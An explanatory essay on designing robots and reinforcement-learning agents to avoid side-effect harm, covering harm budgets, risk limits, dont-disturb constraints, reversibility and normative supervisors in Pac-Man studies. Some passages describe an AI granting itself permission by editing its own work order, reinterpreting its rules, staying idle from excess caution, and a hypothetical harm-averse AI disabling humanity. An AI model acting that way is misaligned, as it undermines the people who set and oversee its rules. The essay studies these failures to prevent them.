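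In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that a strict ranking can satisfy a set of conditions that critics thought no absolute rule could satisfy together. One condition is that some risky acts must be permissible. The cracked wall case alone satisfies this condition, so a rule can meet it and still keep the robot idle on an ordinary day.

A *harm budget* sets a limit on risk and lets the robot do as much of the task as it can within that limit. Engineers often write this as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a job as a series of steps. At each step the job is in some state, such as "half the wall standing, pipe intact", and the robot chooses an action, such as a light blow. The action earns a reward, which here is the share of the wall it removes, and leads to a new state with some probability. "Markov" means that the probabilities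 depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the job got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The constrained version adds a second total, the cost, and a limit on it:

maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, and d is the budget. E is the average over everything that might happen. If the cost is 1 at the step when the pipe breaks and 0 at every other step, the expected total cost is the chance that the pipe breaks during the job.

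With a risk budget of 1%, the best of the four plans is the mixed one, which removes 90% of the wall. The robot can do slightly better by choosing between plans at random. If it used heavy blows everywhere on about 12% of jobs and the mixed plan on the rest, it would average exactly 1% risk and remove about 91% of the wall. The formula permits this because it limits only the average risk. Tenants in the building during a job done entirely with heavy blows would still face a 4% risk, so a designer may want to forbid random choices.

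The budget also provides no way to choose between plans that all exceed it. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) makes this objection to probability limits in general, arguing that a machine forced to choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction needs some reason to prefer the first, even if both are far over the limit. The obvious fix is to have the machine minimise harm when it cannot stay within the budget. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) offers a philosophical method similar to the harm budget, called Filtered Maximization, which gives each outcome a "duty value", discards acts whose expected duty value is too low, and picks the best of the rest.

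A *weighted trade-off* has no limit. Like the formula by Richens and colleagues, it subtracts a penalty, in this case for risk:

maximise R(a) − w × C(a)

The weight w is the number of percentage points of wall that make up for one extra percentage point of risk. Below a weight of about 3, the robot uses heavy blows everywhere. It chooses the mixed plan for weights from there to 75, and light blows for weights from 75 to 300. Above 300, it leaves the wall alone. Huemer favours this method. If a violation of a duty that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, he would give a probability p of violating it the weight p × W.

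A budget and a weight can select the same plan, and software often solves a budget problem by raising the weight until the plan fits. But they respond differently when the value of the task changes. Suppose an impatient client raises the value of removing the wall tenfold. A robot with a weight of 10 would switch from the mixed plan to heavy blows everywhere, raising the tenants' risk from 0.6% to 4%. A robot with a 1% budget would keep the mixed plan. However, a budget gives the robot no reason to reduce risk that is already below the limit. If the mixed plan removed only 61% of the wall, the robot with the budget would still choose it over light blows, tripling the tenants' risk to remove one more percentage point of the wall. It therefore makes sense to use both, with a budget to limit the risk and a weight to discourage needless risk within that limit.

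Lee-Stronach describes how to get a similar result from a single formula by capping the total value of benefits when they compete with a duty. If killing someone counts as −100 and benefits can never add up to more than 10, no benefit can justify more than a 10% chance of killing. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that it is difficult to explain why a benefit to one person should count for less because other people benefit too.

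### Small risks that add up

Probability limits have a well-known problem of their own. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) consider a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Suppose killing an innocent skier is absolutely wrong, but shooting is allowed if the chance that the skier is innocent is below some limit. A second skier on another slope threatens ten other people. If the chance of innocence is just under the limit for each skier, shooting each one is allowed on its own. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the limit, which seems to forbid shooting both.

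Under a 1% limit on the chance of breaking a pipe, a robot may remove either of two walls if each removal has an independent 0.6% chance of breaking one. It may not remove both, because the chance of breaking at least one pipe would be 1 − 0.994 × 0.994, or about 1.2%.

Huemer objects that if each of two acts is acceptable whether or not one does the other, doing both should be acceptable. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like a bomb that one can defuse by cutting either of two wires but that explodes if one cuts both. The two walls differ from the bomb because removing the first doesn't make the second more dangerous. A weighted trade-off avoids the problem because it adds the penalties together. If removing each wall is worth its own risk, removing both is worth the combined risk.

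A designer who wants to keep a limit has to decide what it applies to. A limit on each act is the easiest to evade. If the wall takes 200 blows and each has a 0.01% chance of breaking the pipe, every blow is a hundred times safer than a 1% limit requires, yet the chance of a break over the whole job is about 2%. Nothing in the robot's work settles whether an "act" is a blow, a minute of hammering or a whole wall. (A cap on civilian deaths per strike raises the same question.)

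The harm budget deals with this by setting one limit for the whole job, so the robot has to keep track of how much of the budget it has used. If the software reset the budget to 1% after every safe blow, on the grounds that past blows can no longer hurt anyone, the limit would apply to each blow instead of the job. Huemer uses juries to show an odd consequence of counting past risks. A jury that once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next case, while another jury needs only 95%. That seems absurd, because the defendants have nothing to do with the jurors' earlier trials. Counting past risks is more reasonable for the robot, because the same tenants bear the risk of every blow. The contractor could still get around the limit by splitting one wall into two work orders.

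Applying the limit to a whole fleet would stop that, but it would make the standard very strict. If 1,000 robots each do one job with a 0.6% risk, about six pipes will break on average, and the chance of at least one break is 99.8%. Keeping that chance below 1% would limit the risk of each job to about 0.001%, and that figure would shrink with every robot sold. Huemer argues that the same reasoning would forbid almost any criminal justice system, since a country that holds millions of trials is bound to convict someone innocent. A fleet total is still useful to a manufacturer deciding whether a redesign would pay for itself.

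The limit could instead apply to the total risk each person faces, however many robots or blows contribute to it. This fits the idea of individual rights, but it fails badly on its own. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a just war in two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a missile, killing a million non-combatants. Each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a 10% risk, so a limit of 10% per person would forbid the shot and allow the missile. To prevent this, a designer would have to cap the expected number of victims as well as the risk to each person.

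### Harms that nobody can foresee

An engineer can estimate the risk to a gas pipe, but MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the effects nobody can estimate lead to a much wider paralysis, for people as well as machines. Their 2021 journal article starts from two principles that many critics of utilitarianism accept. The first is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm, and the second is that the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to give someone else an equally large benefit.

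Suppose a woman drives to the supermarket for milk. She slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child may be born. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action that alters about 700,000 people's days has probably changed at least one conception. A single drive may not change any, but the risk is significant. The new child will affect other conceptions, and over the centuries some of the people who exist because of the drive will cause fatal accidents while others prevent them. The woman has no reason to expect her drive to cause more deaths than it prevents, or fewer.

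MacAskill and Mogensen compare her with someone who can win a dollar by rolling enchanted dice that will either save a life or kill someone. Under the two principles, rolling the dice is wrong because the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of killing someone. If driving to the supermarket is like rolling the dice, it is also wrong, and so is almost everything else people do. If she stayed at home, she would merely allow any deaths that occurred. MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd and that defenders of the two principles have to give something up.

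One reply is that people may ignore effects they can't foresee. If "can't foresee" means "below a certain probability", MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button whose chance of killing someone is just under that limit. If a person may ignore that chance of killing one person, they may also ignore the same chance of killing a million, which is clearly wrong. Another reply is that the later deaths result from other people's choices. But selling weapons to a murderous dictator also causes deaths through other people's choices, and it would be wrong even if a competitor would otherwise make the sale.

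A more promising reply is that the drive makes nobody's prospects worse. For any person, it is as likely to prevent a fatal accident as to cause one, so the driver could justify it to everyone in advance. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this reply. In their example, a town considers buying an ambulance whose onboard AI will prevent it from braking for a pedestrian if running the pedestrian over would save a larger number of patients inside. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

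One important difference between the ambulance and the woman buying milk is that the ambulance's AI at some point detects a particular pedestrian and drives on, when that pedestrian's prospects are terrible. D'Alessandro thinks a version of the philosopher Charlotte Unruh's reply is correct. On her view, if the behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. This view lets the demolition robot's designers ignore the robot's effects on future generations, but not the gas pipe, because the robot does increase the tenants' risk.

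MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution, acting with the aim of improving the very long-term future, because the expected good would then be large enough to weigh against the unforeseeable harm. They accept that this is extremely demanding, since it would justify only actions with that aim, which would rarely include a trip to buy milk.

### When imposing a risk is justified

The tenants might claim a right not to be put at risk. Hansson thinks that a strict right like this would make society impossible, because it would forbid anyone to drive a car in a town where other people live. He also denies that the right lapses below some probability, for a reason he borrows from Robert Nozick. People who believe in strict property rights think that stealing even a penny violates those rights. Since their theory sets no minimum size for a harm, it gives no basis for setting a minimum probability.

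Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving is permissible under this proposal if the people it endangers also benefit from a society with cars. Anyone who imposes a risk must justify it, however small it is.

For the demolition robot, this shifts attention from the size of the risk to who gains from it. The contractor has a good case if the tenants will get a safer building, but if only the landlord gains, a 0.6% risk to the tenants is hard to justify even though it is under the limit. The ambulance seems to qualify for an exemption, which counts against Hansson's proposal if MacAskill and Mogensen are right about that case. The attack on the fuel depot almost certainly does not qualify, because the people sheltering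 nearby are not part of any fair exchange of risks with the attacking force. It would need a different justification.

Hansson's concern with individuals also conflicts with a simple weighted trade-off. In one of his examples, gas is leaking inside a chemical factory. The only competent repairman could fix the leak but would have a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so a machine that minimised expected deaths would send him. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the risk on one man.

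*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two defences of the right, a probability threshold and a duty to compensate people whenever one infringes their rights. It finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can explain where the threshold lies. Under a duty to compensate, the contractor might owe money to the whole street after every shift, even if nothing broke. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) looks for the answer in the nature of risk instead of rights, and distinguishes how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. The distinction could matter for machines. A pipe breaking because the robot hit it would be more normal, in that it needs less explanation, than a pipe breaking because of a rare fault in the metal, even if the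 two are equally probable.

### Whether rule-following would make an AI safe

An idle robot is useless. D'Alessandro argues that a powerful AI with strongly harm-averse rules might not stay idle and might not be safe. People would probably replace a machine that kept refusing to work, and a harm-averse rule can also give a machine reasons to interfere with people.

His main example starts from the principle that harms count for much more than benefits. Everyone who is born will suffer, so a machine that applied the principle strictly could conclude that creating people is wrong. Suppose it also expects humans to use it to settle other galaxies or create vast numbers of digital minds. If its rule is to minimise the wrongs it will ever commit, its best option might be to disable humanity first. If its rule forbids committing any wrong along the way, it might instead persuade a few powerful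 leaders that people should stop having children.

This scenario depends on many assumptions, and no demolition robot could carry out such a plan. But the difference between the two rules also matters for ordinary machines. A robot with the rule "do not break pipes" would work carefully or stop. A robot designed to minimise the number of pipes it ever breaks might have a reason to disable its own heavy hammer before the next job.

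D'Alessandro thinks that putting absolute safety rules on top of the moral ones would not settle the matter, because those rules would face the same questions about small risks. He also considers making harm count for only twice as much as benefit, but he worries that the closer the two come to equal weight, the more the theory resembles consequentialism, which judges acts by their results alone. This need not trouble a contractor, who isn't trying to preserve a moral theory. The contractor can choose whatever weight keeps the pipe intact and gets the wall down, and can add a firm limit on the risk to each tenant.

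## Exceptions for the task, and duties that survive them

The harm budget lets the demolition robot work only because it counts a broken pipe as harm but not a broken wall. An engineer has to build this distinction into the robot, most directly through a **task exception**, a stated permission for only the damage that the job requires. The wording needs care, because planning software will evaluate any plan its rules permit, including plans the engineer never imagined.

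### Dont-disturb and restore

Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994) opens with two machines that follow orders badly. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent, told to bring disk use below 90%, deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up.

To prevent this, they wrote two kinds of constraint for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state, W₀, to a state where the goal, G, is true. They assumed that the planner has all the relevant information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action has exactly predictable effects.

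The stronger constraint, dont-disturb(C), protects a condition C throughout the plan. For every object x and every step j:

if C(x) is true in W₀, then C(x) is true in Wⱼ

A dont-disturb constraint always compares the result with the starting state, so the agent must not cause new violations but need not repair old ones. If the constraint protects the privacy of a user's files and one file is already public, the agent can leave it public. A plan with no actions satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so these constraints can never contradict each other.

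The weaker constraint, restore(C), applies only to the state after the last step, Wₙ:

if C(x) is true in W₀, then either C(x) is true in Wₙ or G entails that C(x) is false

Under the restore constraint, an agent may make a mess as long as it cleans up, and it may leave any change that its goal requires. The user's orders take priority over restore but not over dont-disturb, so an agent that could free disk space only by deleting valuable files would have to refuse. Weld and Etzioni chose this ranking because they thought that tidiness, unlike safety, should come second to what the user asks for.

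Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it checks each of the action's effects against each dont-disturb constraint and works out when the effect would violate it. Suppose the constraint is that every file must either still exist or be on a backup tape. Deleting a paper would violate this if the paper is not on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs:

- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner may add it.
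- **Confront.** Some actions do damage only under certain conditions. The planner may add such an action if it makes sure that those conditions are absent.
- **Evade.** If the constraint offers an alternative, such as "or be on a backup tape", the planner can make the alternative true. Here it would archive the paper and then delete it.
- **Refuse.** Otherwise, the planner must drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

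The planner can't disavow the deletion, because the paper existed at the start, and it can't confront the deletion, because deleting a file always removes it. The planner therefore has to archive the paper or refuse.

### How a robot could schedule its own damage

The obvious rule for a demolition robot, dont-disturb(intact(x)), protects everything in the building that is intact at the start. This includes the wall the robot has to break, so it refuses the job.

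Under restore(intact(x)), the robot can start work without a written exception, because the goal entails that the wall will not be intact. Restore is suitable for dust and moved furniture but not for gas pipes, because it constrains only the final state. A robot could burst the gas pipe and mend it after the building had filled with gas. Weld and Etzioni's planner also ignores tidiness until it has a plan for the main goal, and then drops any cleanup task that it can't achieve, so a pipe that the robot couldn't mend would stay broken.

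A better rule is dont-disturb(intact(x) or scheduled(x)), where "scheduled" means on the work order. The wall is scheduled, so the robot may break it. The pipe isn't, so the planner has to deal with any blow that would burst it. If the pipe was already broken when the robot arrived, the planner can disavow the damage. If a blow would burst the pipe only if it is uncovered, the robot can confront the problem by fitting a steel plate first.

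The planner could also evade the constraint by making scheduled(pipe) true. If the robot's software includes an action for updating the work order, the robot could add the pipe to the list and then smash it. The planner would be working as designed, using the same reasoning that led the software agent to archive the paper before deleting it. But a backup removes most of the harm of deleting a file, whereas adding a pipe to a list does nothing about the gas. A machine can safely satisfy an exception by making the damage harmless. "Scheduled", however, was supposed to show that a person had decided to have the pipe removed, and a machine should not be able to give that permission itself.

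There are several ways to prevent this. The engineer can leave out every action that changes the work order, or have the robot read the order once at the start and ignore later changes. Another option is to add the constraint dont-disturb(not scheduled(x)), which forbids the robot to schedule anything that was unscheduled at the start. This could also stop the robot from asking the contractor for permission, if the planner treats the contractor's signature as an effect of asking. It is simpler to keep the list outside the planner's control and let only the contractor change it. (For an armed robot, designers may want two people to approve any change.)

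Even a protected list controls only which objects the robot may damage, not how much damage it does. Weld and Etzioni point out that making an omelette means breaking some eggs, and ask, "How many?" They suggest also requiring the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least might require examining every plan.

### Reversibility as a default

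The wall may contain things the rules don't cover. Gavšin's doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions* (2011), proposes a default for such cases: "Don't do things you can't undo." Maarja Kruusmaa, who supervised the thesis, had earlier proposed the principle with Adam Eppendahl.

Gavšin acknowledges that a robot following only this principle would do nothing in most environments, since that is usually safest. Many useful jobs, such as vacuuming a floor, are also irreversible. His safety module therefore first looks for a rule from the designer that permits or forbids a proposed action. A rule may also require a follow-up, such as telling the user if the robot has pushed something. If no rule applies, the module looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed one and estimates its cost. If the cost is below a threshold, the module allows the action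 and has the robot undo it afterwards.

Gavšin tested whether a robot could learn about collisions from reversibility alone. If a robot starts 12 units from a wall and moves 10 units forward and 10 back, its sensor shows 12 again. If it starts 8 units away, it hits the wall, and after it moves back 10 units the sensor shows 10 instead of 8. The robot uses this mismatch to classify the forward move as irreversible, without any concept of a wall. Gavšin compared this method with a standard learning algorithm that received a reward signal after each move, using two simulated robots of different sizes. Both methods began with 20–40% correct predictions and reached 70–90% after 3,900 steps. The reversibility method finished about 10% behind on the small robot and 5% behind on the large one.

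The other experiment tested the whole module on a task in which a robot had to cover a 5-by-4-metre floor, divided into 80 cells, with a movable object somewhere on it. Gavšin ran the task five times in each of three modes, both in a real room and in simulation.

| Mode | Floor covered | Object at the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action allowed | All 80 cells | 1.5–1.9 m from its starting place, on average | Fastest |
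| Moving the object forbidden | 1 to 4 cells missed | Almost unmoved | At least 50% slower |
| Reversibility test | All 80 cells | Very close to its starting place | 3–10% slower |

With the reversibility test, the robot pushed the object aside, cleaned under it and pushed it back. It covered as much floor as the unrestricted robot, and the object ended up almost where it had started.

This result depends on which changes the software counts. In the experiment, it counted changes in the object's position, so a robot that pushed a chair over someone's foot and then pushed it back would pass the test. Demolition is a harder case than cleaning, because almost everything a demolition robot does to a building is irreversible. The test would still be useful for a cable that appears on no drawing. No rule would permit cutting the cable and the robot couldn't rejoin it, so the robot would leave it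 alone. But the designer's rules take priority over the test, so a broad permission such as "break anything inside the wall" would let the robot cut a cable there without applying the test.

### Duties after the harm

A robot that is permitted to break something usually still has other duties. A contractor who has a robot remove a wall still wants it to keep dust away from the tenants, and to sound an alarm if it bursts a pipe. The duty to sound the alarm arises only if the robot violates its duty not to damage the pipe. Logicians call this a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, and such obligations are difficult to formalise.

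Roderick Chisholm set out the best-known puzzle in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them that he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. The demolition robot can face a case with the same structure:

1. The robot must not break the pipe.
2. It must be the case that if the robot doesn't break the pipe, it doesn't sound the gas alarm.
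3. If the robot breaks the pipe, it must sound the gas alarm.
4. The robot breaks the pipe.

These statements are consistent, and anyone on the site would know what the robot should do next. But standard deontic logic, the traditional logic of obligation, produces a contradiction. It treats a duty as something true in every ideal world, which gives little guidance to a robot that has just broken a gas pipe. Statements 1 and 2 imply that in every ideal world the pipe is unbroken and the alarm is silent, so the robot must not sound the alarm, while statements 3 and 4 imply that it must.

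James Forrester's "gentle murder" paradox of 1984 shows a different problem. Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Smith does murder Jones, so he ought to murder him gently. In the standard logic, a duty to do something implies a duty to do whatever it involves, and murdering gently involves murdering, so Smith ought to murder Jones. A weapon with the rule "if you strike, use the smallest warhead" must not infer a duty to strike from that rule.

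Chisholm and Forrester wrote about duties that apply when someone acts wrongly, but similar duties apply when the harm is permitted. A surgeon who is allowed to cut must still use a clean blade and close the wound. So it is usually safer to make the duty depend on the harm itself than on whether the harm was a violation. Suppose the rule is "sound the alarm if you break a gas pipe without permission". If breaking the pipe is part of the work order, the rule doesn't require the robot to sound the alarm, though the escaping gas is just as dangerous to the tenants.

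### Rules that can lose to other rules

Defeasible deontic logic, a newer system, can represent exceptions and priorities. "Defeasible" means that a conclusion holds only until a stronger consideration defeats it. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives a traffic example. Drivers must not proceed at a red light, but in some places they may turn right at one if it is safe. A program needs the prohibition, the permission, and definitions under which turning right counts as proceeding and coming within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

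The logic has three kinds of rule. A strict rule has no exceptions. A defeasible rule normally applies but can lose to another rule, and a *defeater* blocks a conclusion without establishing the opposite one. A permission works as a defeater, because it removes a prohibition without creating a duty. The contractor's rules might be:

1. Normally, do not break anything. *(defeasible)*
2. If an object is on the work order, rule 1 does not apply to it. *(defeater)*
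3. If a person is within two metres of an object, do not break it. *(defeasible, stronger than rule 2)*
4. If gas is escaping, sound the alarm. *(strict)*

The program accepts a duty if some rule supports it and every opposing rule either doesn't apply or loses to a stronger one. When nobody is near the wall, rule 2 blocks rule 1 and the robot may strike. If a tenant then walks up to the wall, rule 3 defeats that permission and the robot must stop. If the engineer had made rule 1 strict, rule 2 would have no effect and the robot would never start.

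### Teaching Pac-Man not to eat ghosts

Researchers have tested these ideas in the arcade game Pac-Man, which rewards a kind of harm. The player moves through a maze eating dots for 10 points each and loses a point at every step. Eating all the dots wins the game and earns 500 points. Touching a ghost loses the game and deducts 500 points, but for a short time after eating a "power pellet", the player can safely eat ghosts for 200 points each. In the version that most of these studies used, with 97 dots and two ghosts, the highest possible score is about 2,170, or 1,370 for a player that eats no ghosts.

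Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, trained a Pac-Man program to avoid eating ghosts without giving it that rule. The program inferred a large penalty for eating ghosts from 100 example games by a player that avoided them but made a random move 3% of the time, to imitate human error. A policy trained on this penalty averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games, while a policy trained only to score points averaged 1,676 points.

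A third component chose between the two policies at each moment, using a weight that the researchers set between 0 (only points matter) and 1 (only the lesson matters). At weights up to 0.215, the program ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. At moderate weights, it learned to pursue points while the ghosts were dangerous and to switch to the cautious policy when it could eat them. This is a sensible way to follow a rule that matters only some of the time. But because the program's behavior changed so suddenly around 0.22, a small error in the weight could have made it ignore the rule.

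A rule learned from examples is also hard to change, since a new rule needs new examples and more training. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) instead keeps the rules in a separate program written in defeasible deontic logic. At each step, this supervisor removes every move that breaks a rule, and the trained player picks the best of the remaining moves. If every move breaks a rule, the supervisor scores each one by the number of rules it follows minus the number it breaks. Counting every rule equally would work poorly on a building site, where spreading dust would count as much as bursting a pipe. Over 100 games with the supervisor, a player that had learned to eat ghosts ate none, down from about 1.7 per game, and won 92% of games, up from 87%.

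A larger study by the same group, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, ran 1,000 games under each of several sets of rules. The results for the ghost-eating player include these:

| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
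| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid whole areas around the pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The ban on eating ghosts lowered the score but hardly affected the number of wins. Nearly all the remaining violations happened when edible ghosts trapped Pac-Man from both sides, leaving it no safe move. The researchers tried to prevent this by keeping Pac-Man away from power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become edible. That eliminated the violations but made Pac-Man play badly. Sometimes the supervisor removed the best move and the next best was to stand still, so Pac-Man stood still until a ghost ate it. With the widest ban, Pac-Man could not reach some of the dots and never won. These two rows show how much performance suffers when a rule is much broader than the harm it is meant to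 prevent.

Neufeld and colleagues also tested a permission that took effect after a violation. Once Pac-Man had eaten one ghost, it could eat any others in that game. It committed 55 violations in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 under the plain ban. The researchers concluded that the extra rewards had taught the player to get into situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable. That is a reasonable worry about any permission a machine can trigger by breaking a rule, but the evidence for it is weak. The rise from about 43 violations to 55 could easily be chance, and the permission itself explains most of the extra ghosts.

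The researchers then added a contrary-to-duty rule modelled on Forrester's paradox, which requires Pac-Man to stay still if it is going to eat a ghost anyway. They replayed a recorded position in which Pac-Man couldn't avoid the risk of eating a ghost. With the new rule, the supervisor recommended only standing still, because moving east or west would have broken both rules. So the program can keep a duty in force after the main prohibition has failed, though the researchers demonstrated this on only one position.

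### Putting the rules into training

A supervisor that steps in at the last moment can't plan ahead. Neufeld compares it to telling a self-driving car that a road is private only when the car reaches the gate, so that it has to turn back when it could have taken another route from the start. Neufeld therefore also used the logic program during training, to penalise each move that broke a rule, in a much smaller version of the game with one ghost on a 5-by-3 grid.

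| Player | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary training, with supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Training with penalties | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Training with penalties, with supervisor | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Training with penalties greatly reduced the number of ghosts the player ate, but not to zero. With the supervisor alone, the player ate no ghosts but played much worse, because it had learned a strategy that it could no longer use. With both, it won the most games and ate almost no ghosts. For a demolition robot, this suggests training with the site's rules from the start and still checking every blow.

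When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the ghost, the player trained with penalties behaved exactly like one that had never been given the prohibition, eating 0.851 ghosts per game. A permission should do this in the logic, but it left no restraint from the original prohibition. If the contractor wants the robot to be careful with a wall it is allowed to break, a separate rule has to require that.

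The penalties also failed to teach contrary-to-duty rules. Suppose a player must do A, and must do B if it fails. The program treated the duty to do A as a ban on everything else, so it gave B and every other alternative the same penalty. A robot trained this way would have no reason to prefer sounding the alarm to continuing to hammer. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) added a technique for counting violations to extend the range of rules the method can handle. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) used a different method that minimises penalties for violations, and reported case studies in which it handled exceptions, contrary-to-duty rules and duties with a time element.

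More recent work also keeps the rules separate from the reward for doing the job. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) does so because a single reward that balances a mission against obligations and permissions is easy to get wrong. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), default rules produce the agent's obligations, and a ranking of its reasons settles conflicts. The training reward therefore doesn't have to encode how to weigh one obligation against another.

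A machine can behave well in a test without following a rule. In the 2022 study, one player had learned to avoid ghosts altogether because its training never distinguished dangerous ghosts from edible ones. It ate only about 0.07 ghosts per game, even though it had no rule against eating them. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) distinguishes doing the right thing from responding to the right reasons. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes has done something good, but for a reason that doesn't support it. Similarly, a demolition robot that avoids gas pipes only because the pipes in its training were yellow may break the first grey one it encounters.

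### Exceptions that nobody listed

All these methods require someone to write the rules, and critics object that nobody can list every exception in advance. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a mistake in a system they helped to develop. A smart home used the doctrine of double effect to decide what to do about a fire at night. Its designers had given people's safety a value of 10, and having the lights on a value of −1 because lights use electricity. People could not find their way out in the dark, so the home had to turn on the lights before it could evacuate them. Double effect forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one, and the home counted having the lights on as a bad effect, so it did not evacuate anyone.

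Each part of the model looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people asked to approve it would have missed the problem. The developers at first couldn't agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later consequence of having the lights on, rather than as a means to the evacuation. They also recommend checking specific scenarios by computer, such as whether the home evacuates in a fire whatever else is true. These checks can find unexpected conflicts between rules, but only in scenarios that somebody thought to check.

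The philosopher Henry Richardson replied to the general objection in 1990, arguing that people don't need a complete list of exceptions because they can make a norm more specific when a difficult case arises. They add details about who may do what, when, where and by what means, and judge the new version by how well it fits with their other commitments. "Do not break things" might become "do not break things on this site unless they are on the work order", and later "unless they are on the work order and the gas is off".

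Neufeld and colleagues worked in much this way. In an early run of 100 games, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost despite a ban on eating them. The researchers used the supervisor's records to work out how this could happen, then added a rule against entering certain dangerous places when a ghost was near. In the next 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts. The new rule may not have been the cause, because a better-trained player later avoided blue ghosts for 1,000 games without it. The similar-looking rule about power pellets reduced wins to 13.9%, so each revision needs its own test.

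Richardson's reply is convincing for machines that can wait. A demolition robot that finds an unlisted cable can stop, send a picture to the contractor and resume once the contractor has revised the order. Until then it needs a safe default, which Gavšin's reversibility test is meant to provide. A missile usually can't wait, so people have to make its rules specific before launch, when they know less about who is near the target.

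A robot can propose a more specific rule, but the contractor should decide whether to approve it, even though the robot is on the spot and could revise the rule quickly itself. A robot that decides that "do not break pipes" means "do not break pipes that still matter" has done much the same thing as one that adds the pipe to its own work order.

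## Objectives that separate the task's damage from other damage

A weighted trade-off penalizes a robot for damage instead of forbidding it, but it protects something like a gas pipe only if the designer thought to give it a weight. Researchers who study side effects want a penalty that also covers things nobody thought to list. But a penalty general enough to protect everything in a building would also penalize a demolition robot for knocking down the wall it was sent to remove.

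### What a general penalty does to the job

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for removing the wall and loses *b* points for each thing it destroys. The pipe is in the way, and working around it deducts 2 points for time and effort. A careful plan destroys only the wall and scores 8 − *b*. A careless plan destroys the wall and the pipe and scores 10 − 2*b*. Doing nothing scores 0.

The careful plan beats the careless one only if b is more than 2, and it beats doing nothing only if b is less than 8.

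| b | Careful plan | Careless plan | Doing nothing | Robot's choice | Choice if the wall is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 0 | Careless | Careless |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Careful | Careful |
| 9 | −1 | −8 | 0 | Nothing | Careful |

If the designer exempts the wall from the penalty, the careful plan scores 8 and the careless plan scores 10 − b. The careful plan then scores higher whenever b is above 2, so the designer can make the penalty as large as they like without stopping the work.

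Exempting the wall makes a suitable penalty possible where there may otherwise be none. If working around the pipe took 6 points off the score, the careful plan would score 4 − b without the exemption. The penalty b would then have to be above 6 for the careful plan to beat the careless one, and below 4 for it to beat doing nothing. The same problem arises if the software counts the wall as 20 separate panels. The careful plan then scores 8 − 20b, so the robot stays idle unless b is below 0.4, which is far too low to protect the pipe.

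The exemption gives the robot no reason to be gentle with the wall, much as permission to eat a ghost removed all restraint in Neufeld's example. It also requires the designer to list the damage the job requires, and the best-known side-effect penalties are meant to avoid such lists.

### Relative reachability

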